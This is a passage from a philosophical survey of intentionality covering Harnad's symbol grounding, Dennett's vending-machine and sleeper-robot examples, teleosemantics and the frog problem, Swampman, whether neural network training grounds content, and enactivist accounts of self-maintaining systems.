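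- The copies blend into one another, so they can't sort things into kinds. For that, the system needs detectors for the features that separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.
- The system attaches names to the detectors and combines the names. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, "zebra" can simply mean "horse with stripes", and the system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

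Harnad says that a system's symbols have intrinsic meaning if they combine systematically and the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. He allows that this would not guarantee subjective meaning. He agrees with Searle about machines that only manipulate symbols, but thinks that a robot's meaning need not be borrowed. Searle's man could not stand in for such a robot, because its sensors and analog copies would do part of the processing, and that part is not symbol manipulation.

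A detector that separates horses from cows and donkeys might also respond to a good model of a horse. That response could be a mistake, or the detector could be correctly detecting horse-shaped things. The causes that connect Harnad's detectors to the world explain the response equally well either way, so they don't settle which description is correct. Dennett's reply to the view that a machine's meaning is borrowed starts from a machine with the same kind of causal connection.

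### The coin detector that moves to Panama

Dennett had argued with Searle for years and assumed Fodor was on his side. In 1985, when a group of philosophers was discussing how a state can misrepresent something, Dennett suggested starting with a vending machine that accepts a slug (a fake coin). Fodor at once called the example irrelevant, saying Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett concluded that philosophers who disagreed about much else shared a belief he rejected, that there is always a fact about what a person's thoughts really mean, even if no interpreter could discover it.

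Dennett's example is a soft-drink machine in the United States with a detector for quarters, which he calls a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When a quarter goes in, the detector enters a physical state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs also put it in state Q, and the laws of physics explain both cases equally well. People say the machine was right about the quarter and wrong about the slug only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters. If nobody had that purpose for it, someone could just as well describe it as a detector of quarters-or-slugs that has made no mistake.

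Now someone installs the machine in Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. The coins have different designs but the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, so a standard vending machine can't distinguish them. In Panama the machine is used to accept quarter-balboas, so a US quarter now counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

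The move to Panama raises the question of when state Q stopped meaning "US quarter". Dennett makes the case harder by adding a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 after ten years in America and which nobody resets for the move. Following Millikan, he thinks the answer depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picked it because it can recognise quarter-balboas, it identifies the first one correctly, even though the counter might suggest that it mistakes the coin for a US quarter. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. Later ones will mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody sees that the machine is useful and gives it the job of recognising those coins.

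Fodor and Searle could accept all this as a convenient way to talk about an artefact. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people. He imagines a man called Jones who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then takes Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses. Only a biologist with special equipment could tell the two apart. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse, or has he correctly recognised a schmorse? Anyone who is sure that this question must have an answer, however hard it is to find, believes in original intentionality as Dennett understands it.

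Dennett offers another example for readers who share that conviction. The members of a tribe use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Since they know no chemistry, nothing in their past usage or present dispositions favours one meaning over the other. Dennett concludes that neither they nor anyone else can discover which meaning is correct, because no fact settles it.

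That seems right about "glug", but the example shows only that content can be imprecise, since the tribe's word certainly refers to some kind of gas and not to rabbits. It doesn't show, as Dennett needs it to, that interpretation is all there is to content. People also find indeterminacy much harder to accept in their own thoughts. Saul Kripke, discussing what someone means by "plus", voices the natural protest that surely he knows directly that he means addition. Dennett thinks this conviction underlies belief in original intentionality. He argues that if people are products of natural selection, they have no guaranteed access to what their own thoughts mean.

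Bennett objected that a vending machine is an even worse example of an intentional system than a thermostat. Dennett (1993) replied in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that he had chosen it for that reason. Nobody thinks a hidden fact determines which coins the detector gets wrong, so he challenged anyone who believes in such facts about people to explain what about people gives rise to them.

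### The robot that protects a sleeper

An obvious answer is that people are far more sophisticated than vending machines and have purposes of their own. Dennett responds by describing an artefact that also seems to be sophisticated and have its own purposes. A man wants to experience life in the 25th century, and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. His descendants may not want to look after it. He could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway through the site. So he builds a giant robot to carry it.

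The robot's maker is unconscious, so the robot must make its own plans for finding energy and avoiding danger for four centuries. Other people may have built similar robots that compete for the same supplies, so it has to judge when to cooperate with them. It will pursue goals that its maker never thought of, some of which take a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. It would also need to monitor its own states and could explain, if asked, what it took those states to mean.

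On the view that artefacts only borrow their meaning, this robot decides nothing and plans nothing, and it merely behaves as if it did. Dennett then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes human beings in much the same way, as survival machines that evolution built to preserve genes. This suggests an argument:

1. The robot has only derived intentionality, however clever it is, because its design serves the ends of something else.
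2. Natural selection designed people, and the design served to preserve their genes.
3. So people have only derived intentionality.

Dennett admits that it is hard to see how real meaning could come from genes, which have no thoughts and want nothing. He replies that natural selection did the design work, and that it is sensitive to reasons even though it has no foresight and represents nothing. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of their rhythm, so there was a reason for hearts long before anyone could state it. If any intentionality deserves to be called original, he says, it is that of natural selection, and the chain of borrowing ends there.

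However, the meaning of "derived" changes during the argument. The maker had a use in mind for the robot's states, as people do for ink on a page, but natural selection doesn't use or interpret anything. It explains how people came to have brains like theirs, and a property isn't derived just because something outside it explains it. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, gives the example of his shirt, which is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, though nobody would call its whiteness derived.

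Even so, anyone who denies the robot original intentionality *because* it was designed to serve something else's ends must explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people. They can point to some other difference between people and the robot, but then their objection no longer rests on the robot's origin.

### Adams, Aizawa and Nanay on the comparison with people

In the article *The Myth of Original Intentionality*, Dennett defends the same comparison between people and artefacts. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), find four claims that he appears to want to establish there:

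1. Humans lack original intentionality.
2. Humans have only derived intentionality.
3. Original and derived intentionality do not really differ.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

Dennett's claims are hard to reconcile. If original and derived intentionality are not distinct, it makes no sense to add that humans have only the derived kind. And if nothing has original intentionality, derived intentionality has no source, unless it ultimately comes from something without intentionality. The most charitable reading is that Dennett uses his opponents' terms to argue that people and robots share the only kind of intentionality there is, and that nothing has the further kind his opponents believe in.

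Adams and Aizawa argue that Dennett establishes none of the four claims for thoughts. They hold that thoughts have content of their own, and that sentences and street signs get theirs from thoughts. If language instead came first and thoughts took their content from it, language would have non-derived content, so this would not help Dennett. They also reject the idea that the content of people's thoughts comes from their genes. Even if people are born with some representations, these are not representations *for* the genes, since genes do not use them as a driver uses a street sign.

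This is a good objection to claims 1 and 2, but it does less to show that thoughts have a deeper kind of content. Menary (2010), replying to later work by Adams and Aizawa, objects that they rely on underived content without a naturalistic theory of what determines it. They can answer that they only need to show that Dennett's argument fails. Still, someone who can't say what gives a thought its content has no good basis for saying that a robot's states lack it.

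Nanay raises two objections from biology, both about whether natural selection can explain what a mind is for in the way a programmer's design explains what a computer is for.

Some philosophers of biology, most prominently Elliott Sober, doubt that selection explains why an individual organism has the traits it has. Suppose an animal has two offspring, a daughter with a useful new mutation and a son without it. The son dies young, while the daughter survives and passes the mutation on to her own offspring. Mutation and inheritance explain why the grandchild has the trait, and it would have had it even if its uncle had lived. On this view, selection only removes animals. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes build up over many generations. Nanay thinks that Dennett needs Neander's side to be right and that its position looks shaky. But Dennett only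 needs selection to explain why minds of a certain kind are common among humans, and Nanay accepts that Sober's point about individuals would leave this possible.

Nanay's other objection grants that selection can explain traits. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why it has the function of opening bottles. To say that a person's heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood, one must first know that it is the same type of thing as those earlier hearts. Nanay considers three ways to decide this:

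- The heart might count as a heart because it has the function of pumping blood. But that function is what selection was supposed to explain, so the explanation goes in a circle.
- It might count as a heart because of its form. But a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed human heart is still a heart.
- It might count as a heart because the genes behind it are copies of the genes behind earlier hearts. But by this test an eagle's wing is the same type of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

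Counting only recent ancestors doesn't solve the problem with the wing, because the eagle's eye is the same type of thing as the ancient amphibian's eye, however long ago that animal lived. According to Nanay, the cases differ only because selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but began to favour forelimbs for something new. This explanation relies on function again, so the argument is still circular. He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which human intentionality is not, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

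The circle may be avoidable. One could start with a particular heart, trace the chain of copying back through its ancestors, and ask what effect most recently kept that structure in the population, without knowing what the present heart is for. If the circle can't be avoided, the objection threatens every account on which selection gives biological parts their functions, including Dennett's.

Dennett could also question the other half of Nanay's contrast. Someone might set out to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. Dennett denies that the maker's intention settles what the thing is for. He says the same of the Panamanian franchise-holder, who may be a fool, although he had earlier let that man's choice settle what state Q meant. He concludes that we do better to judge a thing's function by what it is good at than by its history. This restores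 the comparison between people and machines but weakens his answer about when the detector's state changed its meaning.

### What each side must accept about the robot

Suppose the robot, two centuries into its journey, finds a source of energy that its maker never knew existed. It learns to recognise the source, stores a record of where to find more, and sometimes mistakes something similar for it. Someone who thinks the robot's meaning is borrowed must say from whom the meaning of this record is borrowed. The maker had no thoughts about that source. The record might inherit its content from his general wish that the robot find energy, but that wish covers every source of energy alike, and the record guides the robot to only one.

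Dretske shares Searle's doubts about present-day computers, but he told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, although it could not have it when first made. On his view, the new record might have a meaning of its own, while the states the engineers built in would not. Dennett, following Fodor, replies that there is no principled point at which learning stops and a state's meaning becomes fixed. He also argues that if trial and error can give a state its function within one lifetime, natural selection can do the same for innate states over many generations.

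Searle can deny that learning makes any difference, because a program could do the learning. He must then accept that two robots could move, plan and report on themselves in the same way for four hundred years even though only one of them ever thought about anything. The difference would lie in causal powers that he has not identified. We could not tell which robot thinks from what it says its states mean, because both robots would say the same things.

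Dennett can say that the robot has beliefs about the new source in the same sense as people have beliefs about food. But he must then accept that, where two interpretations fit a person equally well, there is no fact about what that person really means, and that the person has no special authority to decide. He must also allow that the robot could come to have interests that conflict with its maker's. If another robot persuades it to leave the capsule behind, it has failed by the standard of the man inside. People who choose to have no children likewise do nothing for their genes, but we don't consider that a malfunction.

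## The view that meaning comes from a history of selection

The robot keeps records of energy sources only if they lead it to energy. If its record of the new source did not get its meaning from the robot's maker, the meaning may have come from this history of selection. Defenders of teleosemantics think that a history of this kind also gives the states of animals and people their content.

### From function to content

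The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a state is about whatever causes it, as a simple causal theory holds, then the cause of every apparent error becomes part of the state's content. If someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat, the paper has caused the state, so on this theory the state is about cats or crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake.

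Teleosemantics leaves room for error by using the biological notion of function. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pump blood, so pumping is a heart's function and making a thumping noise is not. A thing can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands secreted it, which is why animals have them.

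Ruth Millikan uses the example of beavers to show how content can be derived from function. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover.

1. Some mechanism uses the signal. In this case, it is whatever makes the other beavers dive when they hear a splash.
2. Natural selection preserved this mechanism because it had a certain effect, which was to keep beavers from harm.
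3. Diving had that effect only when there was danger nearby.
4. So the content of the splash is that there is danger nearby.

If a beaver slaps the water because of a drifting log, the other beavers still dive, but the signal is false. The log caused the splash but isn't part of what the splash means, because diving away from logs never saved any beavers.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, states the rule generally. A state's content is the condition under which the behaviour it prompts will fulfil the function of whatever uses the state. He argues that ascribing content this way reveals a real pattern. The beaver's ears and muscles explain why it dives, but knowing the content of the splash also lets us say when diving will benefit it.

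### Dretske on information and Millikan on use

Fred Dretske's version focuses on the information a signal carries. He says that one state indicates another if, in the local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels began to ring doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the sound would no longer indicate this. A state therefore cannot indicate something that isn't so. To allow for error, Dretske says that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function.

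He saw a problem with this in the case of certain ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down to sediment that contains almost no oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, this looks like a natural example of a mistake. But the bacteria found such places by following the magnetic field, so perhaps the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the field. In that case, they worked correctly and there was no mistake, even though the bacteria died.

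Dretske first responded that only creatures that can learn have states with definite content. If an animal can always learn new signs of the same thing, its state cannot be about any fixed list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so each animal does have a complete list. The requirement would also mean that innate senses could never be wrong. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for content in general, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

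Millikan starts instead from the mechanism that uses the signal. The bacterium benefits from its steering only if its magnets point towards less oxygen, so they represent the direction of less oxygen. The bar magnet makes them misrepresent it. Her account also allows for unreliable signals. Most tail slaps could be false alarms, as long as the true ones saved enough beavers. If tail slaps were sometimes false alarms, then on Dretske's strict definition they never indicated danger, so selection could not have preserved them for indicating it.

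A history of selection seems unable to account for new contents, such as that of the robot's record. Millikan answers with the example of the octopus, whose skin has mechanisms whose function is to produce camouflage. Even a pattern that has never occurred before derives a function from those mechanisms, which is to hide the octopus in that setting. In the same way, a learning mechanism can pass on functions to the new states it produces. It is less clear how far this explanation extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the difficulty of explaining sophisticated thoughts, such as those about democracy or quarks, the most serious objection to these theories, but notes that no rival naturalistic theory has yet explained them clearly either.

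### The frog and the fly

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches an insect. Philosophers disagree about whether the visual signal that triggers this is about flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. Each answer implies a different view of when the frog is wrong. A healthy frog will snap at an edible beetle or at a pellet that someone rolls past it. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will also snap at an experimenter's hand.

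| Proposed content | Beetle | Pellet | Hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fly | Error | Error | Error |
| Food | Correct | Error | Error |
| Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Error |

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's perceptual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. People could describe the state's function either way, but then its content would depend on their choice of description, which the theory was meant to avoid.

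The usual reply is that two properties can always occur together even if only one affects survival, as with the heart's pumping and thumping. This seems to rule out "fly", since an equally nourishing beetle would have done just as well. But Karen Neander points out that it doesn't rule out either of the other two answers. Responding to something small, dark and moving put food in the mouths of the frog's ancestors, and the food helped them survive and reproduce, so every step contributed to the selection of the mechanism.

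Millikan holds that the signal that makes a frog snap means "food". Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, and frogs have the mechanism today because of those occasions. Critics object that this reasoning makes the content too specific. Snapping also didn't help if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so the signal might have to mean "healthy food and no crow".

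Paul Pietroski makes a related objection with a story about imaginary creatures called the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This happens to keep them away from predators, the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She asks how a tortoise could think that there is food somewhere if states can represent only the properties that cause them, since nobody can see that something is nutritious.

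Neander takes the frog's signal to mean "something small, dark and moving". In her view, a signal is about whatever the mechanism that produces it was selected for responding to. Frogs' eyes have never been able to detect nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. They do respond to the light that an insect reflects, but as a means of responding to the insect, so the signal is about the insect. By the same rule, the kimu see the colour red.

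Neander and Peter Schulte argue that her answer fits the science of vision better because, according to mainstream theories of perception, vision represents an object's visible surface features first and its invisible properties only afterwards. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) recommends this kind of empirical test in place of intuitions about frogs. The fit with vision science is a good reason to prefer Neander's account of perception, but her rule doesn't extend to all thought, since a thought about tomorrow, for example, isn't caused by tomorrow.

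Part of the dispute may come from equating accuracy with practical success, as Burge complained that theories of this kind do. When a frog swallows a pellet, its eye has worked properly but its snap has failed to get food. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that earlier accounts cannot solve the problem of indeterminate content and develops a new version of teleosemantics to solve it. Dennett doesn't think the problem needs solving for frogs, and Papineau doubts that creatures without separate beliefs and desires have determinate contents. Human thoughts are a harder case, because people seem able to think about flies without thinking about food.

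### Whether training is the right kind of history

The programmer wrote the grid-world fox's routine herself, so nothing in its history resembles natural selection. Suppose she instead starts with a hundred foxes with random routines. She lets each one hunt, counts its catches, copies the ten best with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Eventually the foxes store the rabbit's position and head for it when the rabbit is behind a wall.

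With the handwritten fox, it was unclear whether the copy recorded where the rabbit is now or where the fox last saw it. On Millikan's theory, the evolved copy is about where the rabbit is now, because heading for the stored square led to a catch only if the rabbit was still there or close by. The copy is therefore false if the rabbit has crossed the grid. Neander's rule, if extended from perception to memory, would probably favour the position where the fox last saw the rabbit, since only that position ever caused the copy.

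This assumes that selection by a score counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the selection process must be non-intentional, meaning that it must not depend on anyone's thoughts or purposes, but it need not be natural selection over evolutionary time. Some defenders of teleosemantics include conditioning, the spread of cultural habits and selection among connections in the brain. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who includes natural selection, contributing to a system's persistence, and learning from feedback. On his view, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that led to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory for artificial systems because theories that rely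 only on evolutionary history have trouble accounting for such systems.

Training a neural network is less like evolution than the foxes' history is. There is usually one network, not a population. A training program calculates a number, the loss, that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, then slightly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls this a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of connection strengths is its role in reducing the loss. Strictly, nothing reproduces, but Justin Garson has argued that selection requires only that some variants persist while others don't. Even this fits loosely, because the training program calculates an improvement instead of trying out variants. Shea's category of learning from feedback fits better and doesn't depend on the analogy with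 evolution.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can connect a network's states to the world. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they describe a network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers have found that such networks can develop internal states that match the position on the board and affect the network's outputs. On their view, if training preserved these states because the match improved the predictions, the states are about the board.

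Someone who thinks a machine's meaning is borrowed will say that the designer supplied the purpose. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, compares a network to a PID controller, a common device for holding something like an oven's temperature steady. Engineers choose the controller's settings so that it will succeed, and they judge whether it has. Kryszak asks why a network should be any different, when people also set its targets.

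An engineer can choose a setting because she knows what it will do, but nobody chose the evolved fox's stored copy. The programmer chose only the score, and she may never discover that the copy exists. Her purpose explains why there was a score, but on this theory, what the copy is about depends on what raised the score. If a typing error made the program reward foxes for reaching the square where the rabbit started, foxes would evolve to remember that square. Their stored copies would then be about the starting square, even though she wanted the foxes to catch rabbits.

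This answers the question of content well, but it gives the stored position meaning only in the weaker sense. It doesn't show that catching the rabbit is good for the fox by any standard of the fox's own.

The designer's influence is greater when people judge the results. Suppose the programmer watches the screen and awards a point whenever she thinks she sees a catch. Selection will then favour foxes that appear to catch rabbits, and some of their states may be about what she can see rather than about the rabbit. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises a similar worry about language models, arguing that their selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the first stage of training, on text, produces states that represent which words occur together, and that later training directs these states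 towards human beliefs. The states would then still have content, but it would not be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that if training rewards accurate answers, success depends on how the world is. The strength of this reply depends on how often the raters can tell that an answer is accurate.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a freak accident in a swamp creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman behaves just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on a history of selection, his states have no content, so he has no beliefs. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic theories, in which this problem was the main reason they didn't accept teleosemantics.

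Few would dispute that Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, since he wasn't there, or that he is wrong if he thinks Davidson's house is his. The objection concerns simpler thoughts, such as the one about the water.

Dretske replies that an appearance of design can mislead us. He imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in its tank. We may want to say that the gauge is broken, but nobody designed it to measure anything, so it hasn't failed to do anything. Dretske thinks we should correct our intuition about Swampman in the same way. However, it is easier to give up the idea that the gauge is broken than the idea that Swampman is thinking. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman sees red when Davidson would, and it presumably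 seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids this problem by holding that consciousness depends on content, so Swampman has neither.

Millikan, Neander and Papineau compare representation to water. People recognise water by its look and taste, but chemists discovered that it is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical composition would not be water. Similarly, Papineau says, Swampman shows all the usual signs of representing things but lacks the history of selection that all real representers share, so he is a fake. Papineau adds that this defence works only because Swampman is imaginary. If many such creatures existed, representers would not all share that history.

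Schulte objects that the comparison with water fails, because being H₂O explains how water behaves, whereas a history of selection doesn't explain what a brain state does now. Swampman's states do exactly the same things without such a history. Papineau replies that Schulte has too narrow a view of what makes something a natural kind, and that history unites representing systems into a single kind. But he concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that philosophers can usefully analyse representation without it. This makes his defence less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a particular agent's states have content for that agent.

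Handwritten programs also challenge the defence, because they really exist. The original fox with a stored copy of the rabbit's position behaves as if it represented the rabbit, but no process of selection produced its routine. Papineau could answer that the fox's meaning is borrowed from a programmer whose own thoughts do have the right history. He would then have to say that the handwritten fox's meaning is borrowed and the evolved fox's is not, even if their code is the same.

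Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, keeps the requirement that content depend on structures that persist because of what they do, but argues that Swampman's states can come to meet it. For example, if a brain state leads Swampman to dry land and persists because it keeps doing so, it begins to have a history of its own.

Other philosophers give up the historical requirement. On some theories, a state's function is what it contributes to an organism's flourishing now. Van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, proposes that organisms contain a process that continually estimates their chances of surviving and reproducing, and that content comes from the parts of this estimate. A duplicate of a person would contain the same process, but van Hateren acknowledges that there is no independent evidence that the process exists. The blog post *Teleosemantics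 & Swampman* ascribes meaning to Swampman's thoughts because treating them as optimised to match the world explains them well, much as the desire to win explains a grandmaster's moves. This brings the theory close to Dennett's, and it would then need its own answer to Block's lookup table.

### Identical agents with different meanings

If history matters, two physically identical agents can differ in what their states mean. Suppose two programmers each evolve a creature with a sensor for red squares. In one world, red squares contain food. In the other, they are the only squares that predators cannot enter. Both creatures evolve the same routine, which takes them to the nearest red square. A random number generator then produces a third creature with that routine by chance.

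On Millikan's account, the sensor's signal means food in the first creature and safety in the second. On Neander's, it means red in both, because both sensors evolved to respond to red. In the third creature, it means nothing on either account. All three creatures make the same moves on a grid where red squares contain food and predators can enter those squares. There, on Millikan's account, the first creature's signal is true, the second's is false, and the third's is neither.

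Many philosophers who reject teleosemantics still agree that content depends on more than what is inside the head. Hilary Putnam argued that a person's thoughts about water are about H₂O because that is the liquid in their surroundings, and that a duplicate who lived among a different liquid would be thinking about something else. So showing that identical agents can differ in meaning is not enough to refute teleosemantics.

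Fodor objects that science should classify things by their causal powers, which are the same in all three creatures. Defenders of teleosemantics answer that biology often classifies things by history. A failed kidney is still a kidney, although it can't do what healthy kidneys do. This shows that classifying by history can be scientifically respectable, but not that it helps explain what an agent does next. History explains why the first two creatures have their routine and lets us predict that it will work in places like those where it evolved. But knowing this history doesn't improve predictions of their next move, and nobody could recover it by examining the finished code.

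## The view that only a self-maintaining system has meaning of its own

Swampman has no history, but he would die within days if he found nothing to drink. Water therefore seems to be good for him from his first moment, whatever his thoughts are about. Enactivists, whose school began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, base a theory of meaning on such facts. They hold that things can matter only to a system that must keep acting to exist. Whether a system is like this depends on how it works now, not on its ancestry or anyone's use for it.

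### How an organism gets a standpoint

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed the central idea in the 1960s. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter. An organism lasts by replacing its matter, and it dies if it stops. Jonas's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism exists only while it keeps exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
2. It has to carry out this exchange itself, and it can fail.
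3. So whether it goes on existing depends on what it does and what it meets.
4. So some of the things it meets are good for it and others are bad for it, by a standard that nobody else has set.

The last step needs more support than the others give it. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax and draws in the air it needs. A draught can put it out, but few people would say draughts are bad from the flame's own standpoint.

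The biologists Humberto Maturana and Varela described more exactly how organisms differ from flames. In the early 1970s, they coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production. A system is autopoietic if its processes make the parts that keep those processes running, including a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. A flame makes no such boundary. As Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, autopoietic theory holds that producing oneself and separating oneself from one's surroundings are necessary and sufficient for life, and that every living thing is also a cognitive system.

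The parts of a cell are also precarious, which means they would break down or drift apart if the rest of the cell stopped renewing them. This matters to the argument because a system that would last no matter what it did would have nothing to lose.

Maturana and Varela at first denied that organisms have purposes and attributed all talk of purpose to observers. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber combined autopoiesis with Jonas's argument to conclude that an organism has purposes of its own. Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. Chemically, the sugar is a molecule with a certain structure, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Enactivists conclude that the bacterium's own activity gives the sugar its significance. They call this sense-making, which means that an organism regulates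 its interactions with the world according to what they contribute to its continued existence.

### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argued that autopoiesis, or self-production, is not enough for sense-making. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either maintains its organisation or disintegrates, but things can go better or worse for an organism long before it dies.

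Suppose that a cell dies when its store of energy reaches zero. Two cells each have 30 units, but one is losing five a minute and the other is gaining five. Both are producing themselves, so both are equally autopoietic. A biologist can calculate that the first has six minutes left at this rate. If nothing in that cell responds to the fact that it is losing energy rather than gaining it, the danger exists only in the biologist's description. A thick-walled cell might survive many such dangers without responding to any of them.

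Di Paolo also requires adaptivity. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, tell whether a change is taking it towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it acts to reverse changes that take it towards that limit. The cell that is running out of energy would be adaptive if its decline made it swim off in search of sugar. On this account, the decline is already bad for the cell before it dies, because the cell's own regulation works to correct it.

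Adaptivity excludes the flame and allows for degrees of good and bad, but it also takes the theory some way from its origin. In *Enactive approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such developments as extensions of the autopoietic framework and "perhaps even departures" from it.

Critics doubt that the addition is enough. On the original theory, survival is the only standard for how well an organism is doing. Barrett complains that Weber and Varela left it unclear whether they had gone beyond this, and that later work on adaptivity does not clear it up. *Living systems*, an article on the differences between Maturana and the enactivists, objects more basically that facts about how an organism and its environment affect each other do not justify describing the organism in terms of purposes. *Living systems* has a point, because one can describe the hungry cell completely without the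 word "bad". Low energy causes the cell to swim, swimming often leads it to sugar, and sugar raises its energy.

Bennett's unity condition offers a partial answer. A cell that swims to sugar, retreats from acid and repairs its membrane does three chemically different things, all of which keep it going. This shared effect justifies saying that the cell has the goal of keeping itself going. Dennett could accept that too, since it describes a pattern in the cell's behaviour. Enactivists add that the pattern amounts to a standpoint belonging to the cell, but adaptivity alone doesn't establish this.

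The theory also explains more about what matters to an organism than about what its internal states represent. In 1969, the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they cannot use as food. An enactivist can say that such a bacterium is failing by the standard of its own upkeep, without mentioning its ancestors. But this leaves open whether the signal inside the bacterium wrongly represents food or correctly represents a certain chemical. Millikan and Neander disagreed over the same problem in the case of the frog. Sims says that bacteria have "weak intentionality", meaning that their internal states direct them towards conditions they must stay in to survive, but are not thoughts that could be true or false. He places these states at one end of a continuum, with human concepts at the other.

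### Why a sensor and a body are not enough

From the late 1980s, many roboticists stopped writing programs that reasoned about stored descriptions of the world and built robots that responded to the world directly. What such a robot senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses next. Some roboticists said that this loop eliminated Harnad's symbol grounding problem, since the robot's senses connected everything it did to the world.

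Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, accept that an agent needs such a loop but deny that the loop is enough, since a thermostat has one too. The computer scientist Stan Franklin had written that the single overriding concern of any autonomous agent, whether a human or a thermostat, is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that the thermostat's agenda came from its designer, so the thermostat has concerns only in a metaphorical sense.

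This view draws on Hans Jonas's criticism of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In the 1940s, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system, such as a target-seeking torpedo, detects how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the distance. Jonas asked whether sensing and steering were enough for purpose, or whether the torpedo also had to be a whole to which the purpose could belong. He answered that an organism must stay active to exist, whereas a machine exists even when idle. The torpedo's existence doesn't depend on reaching its target, and it is destroyed if it does.

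Designers might try to supply what is missing by giving a robot motives. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke agree that these inputs help produce the robot's behaviour, but say it is misleading to explain the behaviour by a desire to drink. In their view, a built-in "value system" only complicates the relation between the robot's sensors and its motors. An observer still has to specify that one input means thirst.

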